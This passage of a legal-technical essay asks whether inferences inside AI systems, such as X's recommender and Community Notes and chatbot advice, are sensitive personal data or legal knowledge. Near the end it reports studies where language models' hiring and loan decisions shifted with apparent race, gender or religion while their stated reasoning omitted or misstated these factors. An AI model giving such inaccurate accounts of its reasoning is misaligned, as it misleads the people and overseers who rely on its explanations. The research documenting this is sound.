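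The Meta ruling also dealt with mixed data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) quotes the passage. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The exception for public data requires that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

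These rulings set few limits. Baker McKenzie concludes that it does not matter how likely anyone is to make the deduction, but also reports that a medicine order counts when the customer will probably use the product. So the link between the data and the trait may need some minimum strength, which its summary does not specify. In all three cases, a person with ordinary knowledge could have made the deduction from the data, and none of the cases concerned information computed inside a neural network.

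### Possible, actual and intended inferences

The Court's test is what someone could infer. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, puts more weight on what an organisation intends. Under the regulator's guidance, *What is special category data?*, inferred data fall under Article 9 if the organisation intends to infer a sensitive trait or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. A shop may keep its customers' surnames without meeting the conditions of Article 9, even though many surnames suggest an ethnicity. A user's post from a place of worship is unlikely to be special category data until the platform infers the user's religion from it or targets the user on that basis.

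If the test is what someone could infer, what happens inside a network hardly matters. X's map can't contain more information about users' politics than the data used to make it, so if the map reveals their politics, those data do too. Article 9 would then cover the data even if X deleted the recommender.

A test of what a system actually inferred would make the law depend on experiments such as probing, ablation and swapping. It would better match the ordinary meaning of "infer", but a company could avoid the law by not looking inside its models. A test of intention is easier to apply, because documents and staff can provide the evidence, but it excludes unplanned effects on people.

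### X's advertising labels and Community Notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare several systems at X, from one that labels people openly to others in which a political ordering emerged from training. The clearest case is advertising, where X let advertisers target or exclude users by sensitive traits, as AI Forensics, an NGO with which Bouchaud works, revealed in June 2025. The energy company TotalEnergies excluded people interested in Green politicians and "kosher" products, and Dell excluded people who engaged with content labelled "#lesbian". The European Commission excluded people with political labels provided by X, such as "fascist" and "communist".

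X stored these inferences as labels and let advertisers use them, so no one needs to inspect a network to find them. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans, without exception, advertising based on profiling with special category data. Nine NGOs have filed complaints. X could solve the problem by deleting the labels.

Community Notes is harder to change, because it needs to know where people stand. Users write notes that add context to posts, other users rate them, and X displays the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. In its basic form, the algorithm that X has published predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

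$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $i_u$ is how generous the user's ratings generally are, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is after adjusting for the other terms. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If a note is at 1, the last term adds 0.8 to the predicted rating from a user at 0.8 and subtracts 0.8 from the predicted rating from a user at −0.8. This term can therefore account for the ratings when only one side likes the note, and $i_n$ stays low. But it can't raise both sides' predicted ratings at once, so if both sides like the note, $i_n$ rises and X may display it.

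Without being given political labels, the algorithm learned the scale that best predicts who agrees with which notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 13 countries that this scale matches traditional measures of ideology. X set the algorithm to rely mainly on users' positions on this scale, $f_u$. Setting every $f_u$ to zero would leave a system that rewards notes for being popular, so the system cannot do its job without the inference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that X must either get users' informed consent or give up the system. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have announced or introduced similar systems.

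### The left-right direction in the contact recommender

X's engineers apparently never designed the contact recommender to identify users' viewpoints. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the left-right direction in its map with ideology estimates based on political surveys, and with whether users follow members of parliament from left-wing, centrist or right-wing parties. Other directions in the map correspond to age, gender and interests such as news or sport. They found that no combination of these explains the left-right direction, so X couldn't defend it as a by-product of knowing users' ages and interests.

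Removing the direction made the suggested accounts more politically diverse, as described earlier, and they remained just as relevant. This makes the recommender easier to fix than the article's title, *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, suggests. The article may be right that any effective model trained on online behaviour will learn people's politics, but if suggestions are as good without this information, X can remove it with little loss. This result comes from a reconstruction of X's system, so X would have to confirm it on the real one.

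Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used estimates of many users' politics to find the direction they removed. A platform that made such estimates would probably break the rule it was trying to follow. They propose training the model so that it can't predict the politics of known public figures and parties, which would require no estimates for ordinary users. This might not be enough, because a model could become unable to predict politicians' politics while still sorting everyone else by theirs.

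### Traits that chatbots infer from cues

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that language models, including GPT-5, infer traits that users never state. The models implicitly infer ethnicity from a user's name and gender from a sport the user mentions. These inferences can affect career advice. The models are more likely to recommend nursing over medicine to a user who does ballet than to one who wrestles.

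A model that gives different advice when the prompt mentions ballet may have inferred gender, or it may have learned a direct association between ballet and nursing. Replacing the internal state for "woman" with the one for "man", while leaving "ballet" in the prompt, would help show which it did.

The law also treats the two traits differently. Article 9 lists racial or ethnic origin but not gender, so an inference from ballet to "woman" involves personal data but not special category data. Discrimination law may be more relevant to the advice about nursing. The clearest case under Article 9 is the "romance" persona of Grok, X's chatbot, because the operator intends the inference and gives the model written instructions to find out the user's sexual orientation.

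### Whether Article 9 covers all of these systems

The systems differ less in what someone could deduce from their data than in what they derive and what their operators intend.

| Case | Could someone deduce the trait? | Does a system derive it? | Does the operator intend this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a partner's name | Yes | No | No |
| Keeping surnames in a customer database | Often | No | No |
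| X's advertising labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Community Notes | Yes | Yes | Viewpoints yes, politics less clearly |
| X's contact recommender | Yes | Arguably | Apparently not |
| A chatbot whose advice depends on the user's name | Often | Arguably | Apparently not |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Article 9 covers all four kinds of system they discuss. The GDPR doesn't distinguish between sensitive data a company collects and sensitive data it infers. They also equate the recommender's computation with the "intellectual operation" of deduction that the Court described in the Lithuanian case.

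The Court used the phrase slightly differently, to mean a deduction that someone could make. The partners' names were therefore special category data whether or not anyone had made that deduction. The conclusion about the recommender still follows, since anyone can guess the politics of a person who follows ten politicians from one party. But on this reading, the left-right direction is only evidence that the underlying data reveal people's politics. Removing the direction would not make X compliant, because X would still store and use the lists of accounts that people follow.

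X could reply that such a broad test covers almost everything. Newspapers record which articles their subscribers read, and supermarkets know who buys halal meat. If all of this is special category data, rules designed for a few kinds of information would apply to most of the online economy. X could add that anyone can understand a pharmacy order, but a position on an unlabelled line reveals nothing without separate estimates of users' politics. It could also argue that the recommender treats people as similar to others who follow similar accounts, not as conservatives.

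The argument from breadth is the best of these, but it supports changing the law more than reading it differently, since the Court has already applied Article 9 to orders for non-prescription medicines. The argument about the unlabelled line helps only if X has nothing else, but X also has the lists. The argument from similarity is true but incomplete, because the removal experiment shows that the political part of the similarity affects whom people are advised to follow.

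The British test of intention would be a reasonable compromise. It would cover the advertising labels and probably Community Notes, but not a recommender whose political direction nobody planned. It would also cover the platform that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti worry about, which finds such a direction and uses it for targeting, because that platform would intend to treat people differently based on their inferred politics. The test doesn't settle the case of a platform that finds the direction and leaves it in place, where the outcome may depend on what the platform knew.

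Even if Article 9 applies, an exception may allow the processing. Someone who follows politicians from a public account may have intended everyone to see whom they follow, but someone who only reads the politicians' posts has not intended to make that public. Explicit consent would cover both cases, provided that X asked for it clearly and users could refuse.

### California's test of use

California's privacy statute gives consumers the right to see the personal information a business holds about them. Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, concluded that this right covers inferences the business generated internally if two conditions hold. The business must have drawn the inference from one of the kinds of information listed in the statute, which cover nearly everything a business could know about a consumer. It must also have used the inference to create a profile, which they explain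 as predicting an important characteristic of the consumer.

Their example of an inference that a business need not disclose is a nine-digit zip code worked out from a customer's details and online postal information to deliver a parcel. This holds if the business then deletes the code and doesn't use it to identify or predict anything about the customer. An inference about what the customer tends to do, by contrast, becomes part of the customer's profile.

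This test is closer to causal use than to decodability, but it also depends on what the business uses the inference for. If a chatbot works out that a user from Dallas lives in Texas, answers a question about sales tax and discards the result, the inference resembles the zip code. X's recommender uses a person's position to predict whom they will want to follow, so the position seems to meet the second condition. It is less clear what X would have to disclose, because it holds a list of numbers and no statement about politics. Bonta and Lee write that a business must disclose the individual results of its algorithm but can withhold the algorithm itself if it is a trade secret. The list of numbers would be an individual result, but it would mean nothing to the person who received it.

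California can use a broader definition than the EU because the legal consequences are lighter. Its statute lets people see an inference, whereas Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies.

In 2024 California passed AB 1008, which specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This test depends on what a system could output, not on what a business uses an inference for. A language model that can state a private person's address easily meets it. The recommender outputs only suggestions. Outsiders can estimate people's politics from enough of them, but it is doubtful that this counts as outputting the information.

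### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

AB 1008 raises the question of whether a model's weights are themselves personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relationships between them, so on this view merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to training on personal data and to a system's inputs and outputs.

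The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It concluded that such data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the parameters look nothing like the original records. A model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data about individuals in its training set, or to obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

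Suppose a model reliably gives the right birthplace for a little-known person. In Hamburg's view, the system produces personal data when it answers, but the model doesn't contain the birthplace beforehand. The EDPB would say the model isn't anonymous if anyone can get the birthplace by asking. The EDPB's test resembles the definition of usable information, which depends on what a limited reader can extract. It also doesn't require locating the fact in the weights, which researchers often can't do. But under this test, a better extraction method could turn an anonymous model into personal data without changing its weights.

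The dispute matters less for X's map than for language models, because the map has a separate position for each account, and that position is hard to describe as anything but data about the account's owner. The EDPB's opinion also doesn't address the main question about the map, because it expressly doesn't analyse special category data, and its test of anonymity concerns people in the training data, not a model's inferences about new users.

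Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, which is whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German organisation that represents songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models output song lyrics nearly word for word, and the court held that the parameters contained reproductions of the lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the photographs used to train it.

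The contrast between the rulings is smaller than it looks, because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, and the London court was applying a different statute to a different kind of model. Still, the Munich court inferred what a model contains from what people can get out of it, as the EDPB does, while the London court looked for a stored copy. Both were first-instance rulings. Copyright protects a particular expression, so a model can contain the fact that someone is conservative without containing a copy of any text about it.

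### Proposals to amend the GDPR

A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, leaked in November 2025 and would have settled the question about Article 9 in platforms' favour. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, it limited the stronger protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept that protection, but a pattern of visits to a political website would not. X's left-right direction would almost certainly not have qualified for it.

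The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal, and the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The published version instead added new conditions under which organisations may process special category data (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*).

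The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It would also allow AI models to be trained on sensitive data, with new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that companies could train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", and that people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

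The campaign group noyb claims in *AI* that the text would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. That claim goes too far for special category data under the current rules, because legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions in Article 9. How much the change would help X depends on whether the new allowance for sensitive data covers running a recommender as well as training one. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, and the Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does, so for now the Court's broad reading of Article 9 still applies.

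### When the inference is wrong

An inference can be personal data even if it is false. In the Meta and Lindenapotheke cases, the Court held that data can reveal a sensitive trait even if the person doesn't have it. The ICO applies its test regardless of how confident an organisation is in an inference, and the EDPB expects that people may extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from models. Bonta and Lee point out that wrong inferences about matters such as pregnancy or addiction can be especially painful.

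It is sensible for the law to cover wrong inferences, because they can do as much harm as right ones. A platform that mistakes a socialist for a conservative still chooses what that person sees on the basis of politics. Both the GDPR and California's statute give people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right is hard to apply to a position on an unlabelled line. To correct the socialist's position, the platform would have to ask about the person's politics and record the answer, which is also special category data.

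## When the law treats a fact as known or used

Article 9 can apply to an inference that nobody knows about, but many other legal rules depend on what someone knew. Those rules attribute knowledge to people and companies, not to software. So even if researchers agreed that X's recommender had inferred a user's politics, a court applying such a rule would still have to decide whether anyone at X knew this.

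### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Someone has actual knowledge of a fact if they know it, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable person in their position would have known it. Courts can't observe what people know, so they usually infer actual knowledge from the circumstances. In Singapore, for example, a court may find that someone actually knew of an error if they were probably aware of it. This can make the two kinds of knowledge hard to tell apart.

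Wilful blindness covers people who avoid finding out a fact. The main American authority is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer. To supply the US market, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied everything but the appearance of an SEB fryer that was made for sale abroad and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design, and he didn't find SEB's patent.

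Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe the patent only if it knew that they were infringing it. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness meets this requirement. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is negligent. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that test, partly because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

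Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge because a person can think a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also suggested that how much we blame people for avoiding a fact may depend on why they avoided it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge.

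### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that two companies' programs made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. If the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from, the software would offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price Boonen had set of 10 bitcoin per unit.

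In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine left the exchange with very few orders. Its system wrongly flagged two customers as borrowers who might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

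Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew this, or should have. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until afterwards, so the majority considered what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. They concluded that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also doubted that the customers had made the kind of mistake that can undo a contract.

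Jonathan Mance, dissenting, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have recognised an error at once, as B2C2 did when it emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's approach relies on B2C2's software being deterministic, which they define as always giving the same output for the same input. They add that such software does only what its programmer programmed it to do. Both descriptions fit B2C2's program, but many neural networks fit only the first. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling gives the same output for the same input, yet nobody chose its responses one by one. The engineers who built X's recommender apparently never planned its left-right direction, so a court would learn little about it from what they had in mind when they wrote the code. The trial judge had already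 expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Other parts of the reasoning apply more easily to trained networks. The majority required only that Boonen had foreseen mistakes of this kind, not these particular trades. By analogy, X would need to know that its system sorts users by their politics, but it would not need to know that a certain user is conservative. The majority also took into account anything the person running the program learned before the trades. If X discovered the left-right direction and kept using it, the engineers' original ignorance would be a weak defence. But the majority had in mind someone who keeps a program running in order to profit from a mistake, so merely leaving the direction in place might not be enough.

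Mance's test would be harder to extend to the inside of a network, because a reasonable person could not interpret a list of activations without analysis. B2C2's staff could see immediately that something had gone wrong with the trades.

### Possession, use and awareness

American law forbids people to trade shares "on the basis of" important information that isn't public, if doing so breaches a duty of trust. Suppose an executive decides to sell some shares to pay for a house, then learns that the company is about to announce bad results, and sells them as planned. The executive had the information but may not have used it.

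Three federal appeals courts disagreed about such cases, according to FindLaw's *SEC Clarifies Insider Trading Rules*. Some decisions suggested that trading while in "knowing possession" of the information was enough, while others required proof that the trader had used it. According to Bitar, one of these courts adopted the use test in *SEC v. Adler* in 1998, and this ruling and another seriously hampered enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

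The SEC responded in 2000 by adopting Rule 10b5-1 in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*. Under the rule, a trade is "on the basis of" information if the person making it was aware of that information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). This standard is close to knowing possession, so the executive would normally be liable. The rule may not settle the question, because Horwich (2024) disputes its validity and American courts have become less willing to defer to agencies.

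The executive would have a defence if the sale followed a binding plan made before the executive learned of the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) allows the plan to include an algorithm or computer program that determines the amount, price and date of each sale. Anything the executive learns after making the plan doesn't count as the basis for the sale, whereas in Quoine's case later knowledge could have counted against B2C2.

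A successful probe is evidence that a neural network possesses information, and ablation can test whether the network uses it. Awareness has no obvious counterpart, though the closest is perhaps content the network can verbalize. One practical reason for the law to prefer awareness to use as a standard is that nobody can rerun an executive's decision without the information. Researchers can do roughly this with a network, although backup components may compensate for what was removed and the ablation may damage the network more generally. A law about what models do with information could therefore more reasonably require proof of use, provided that whoever has to prove it has access to the model.

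A company can also hold information that the people making a decision don't have. Suppose a bank's merger advisers know about a planned takeover, and its traders buy shares in the target without knowing about it. Bitar explains that the bank has a defence if the people who decided on the trade were unaware of the information and the bank had reasonable safeguards, such as barriers between departments. So the advisers' knowledge alone doesn't make the bank liable, much as a fact in an idle unit of a network doesn't explain the network's output.

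### When a decision uses a proxy for race

American discrimination law also distinguishes between using a trait and producing unequal results. Disparate treatment means intentionally using a protected trait, such as race, for a prohibited purpose. A disparate impact claim starts from significantly different outcomes for a protected group, whatever caused them. Many cases fall between the two, because a system that never receives someone's race may still base its decision on a proxy for it.

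Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define this as proxy use. A program has proxy use of a trait if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the output. If $X$ is the intermediate result and $Z$ the trait, they measure the association by

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

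The conditional uncertainties in the numerator are the same kind used in mutual information, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $Z$ together. The measure is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the output changes when one person's intermediate result is replaced with that of another person chosen at random.

Suppose equal numbers of people apply for a loan from four areas. Everyone in areas W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. In each area, half of the applicants are keen on the loan and half are not. A bank could use any of these rules:

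| Who gets an offer | White applicants with an offer (%) | Black applicants with an offer (%) | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in W1 and W2 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in W1 and B1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keen applicants in W1 and W2, and applicants in B1 and B2 who are not keen | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last rule resembles what Datta and colleagues call masked proxy use, because the bank makes its offers to Black applicants only where they are unlikely to accept. The rule first checks whether an applicant lives in W1 or W2. The result of this check and the applicant's race determine each other, so both conditional uncertainties are zero and the association is 1. If we replace one applicant's result with a random applicant's, the result changes half the time, and the decision changes whenever the result does, so the influence is 0.5.

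The middle rule checks whether someone lives in W1 or B1, and the result is independent of race. Each conditional uncertainty is 1 bit and the joint uncertainty is 2 bits, so the association is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The middle and masked rules make offers to the same share of each race, but only the masked rule has proxy use.

The measure checks prediction in both directions because an input often predicts race without being equivalent to it. An applicant's area reveals their race, but their race only narrows the area down to two, so area scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If predicting race were enough to make something a proxy, almost any model with many inputs would have proxy use. Even with this measure, the middle rule would count as proxy use if the association threshold were 0.5 or lower.

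Datta and colleagues apply the definition to models such as decision trees, whose steps an analyst can list. A neural network has no such list, and any direction in its activations could count as an intermediate result, so the choice of directions matters, as it does for swaps. Datta and colleagues also admit that many weak proxies could together have a large effect even though the method misses each one.

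Proxy use is not always unlawful, and the definition leaves people to decide when it is. American law doesn't treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they are closely linked to race, and a business necessity can excuse the use of other proxies.

### Hiring decisions and silent reasoning

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in the race or gender they suggested. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this mostly worked. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Any bias consistently favoured Black candidates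 over white ones and women over men.

In another test, the researchers replaced the candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, to signal that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory to signal that a candidate was white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, though something else about the colleges could also explain this.

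To investigate, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race using separate, artificial examples. They then changed each activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the direction, with length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If those averages were 3 and 1, every activation would end up at 2 along $u$, whereas ordinary ablation would set it to 0. The researchers did the same for gender. In this test and another realistic one, the racial gap had been as large as 7.6 points and typically fell below 2.5. The direction came from examples that contained no information about these colleges, so the models were probably responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. This is good evidence of proxy use, because the information was associated with race and influenced the decision.

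The models' written reasoning didn't mention this influence. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned either trait as a reason. But this evidence comes from commercial models, and the experiments on internal directions used open ones, so the study didn't show any single model both using an internal representation of race and leaving race out of its reasoning.

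*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found similar unstated effects in hiring, of about 3 to 5 percentage points. It counted a bias as unverbalized if models cited the trait as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same debts. Models often left the trait out of their stated reasons, but in many other tests they cited it.

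An employer who read only the model's reasoning might honestly believe that race played no part. That belief would be a defence against a claim that the employer knowingly discriminated. It would be a weaker defence against a claim of constructive knowledge, because the employer could have submitted the same CV under different names without access to the model's activations. Ignorance would matter even less in a claim of disparate impact, which starts from the outcomes.

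### Whether an operator can still claim ignorance

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that once tools can identify the internal variables that correspond to political opinion, "claiming ignorance" of the profiling becomes untenable. But the existence of a tool doesn't give a company actual knowledge. It supports a finding of constructive knowledge only if a reasonable company would have used the tool, which depends on the cost, the likely harm and how well the tool works.

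The argument is stronger against X than against companies in general. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have published evidence about X's own recommender, so X now at least has reason to check. A small shop that uses someone else's recommender has less reason to suspect a political direction and probably could not find one.

Companies that run a recommender with such a direction could fall into any of these categories:

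| The company's situation | Closest legal category |
|---|---|
| It finds the direction and confirms that suggestions depend on it | Actual knowledge |
| It thinks the direction very probably exists and cancels an audit to avoid confirming this | Wilful blindness |
| It knows of a substantial risk and carries on without good reason | Recklessness |
| It doesn't realise there is a risk but should have | Negligence |

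A rule that requires actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to look, because a company that searches its model may find something it then has to act on. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes this incentive. Under the Supreme Court's test, a company that never runs a probe isn't wilfully blind, even if it suspects what the probe would show. It would have to do something to stay ignorant, such as forbidding its engineers to investigate. Hiring an auditor but withholding the data needed to find the direction would be much like Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer.

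A bank that separates its advisers from its traders also keeps people ignorant on purpose, with the law's approval, but its barrier stops the information from affecting the trade. If X refuses to examine its recommender, the political direction still affects the recommendations of whom to follow. Removing the direction would be closer to what the bank does.

Some companies might have a respectable reason not to look, since estimating users' politics to find the direction could itself break data protection law. Kennedy's point about motives would matter here. But a platform could start with politicians whose party is public, so privacy doesn't excuse refusing to do any investigation.

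Constructive knowledge handles the problem better, because a company can't avoid it by staying passive. The standard should still distinguish between finding that a model contains information and finding that the model uses it. If a probe succeeds, the company learns that its model contains information about politics or race, which is a reason to test whether removing that information changes the output. If courts treated the probe result alone as knowledge of profiling, companies would have another reason not to run the probe.
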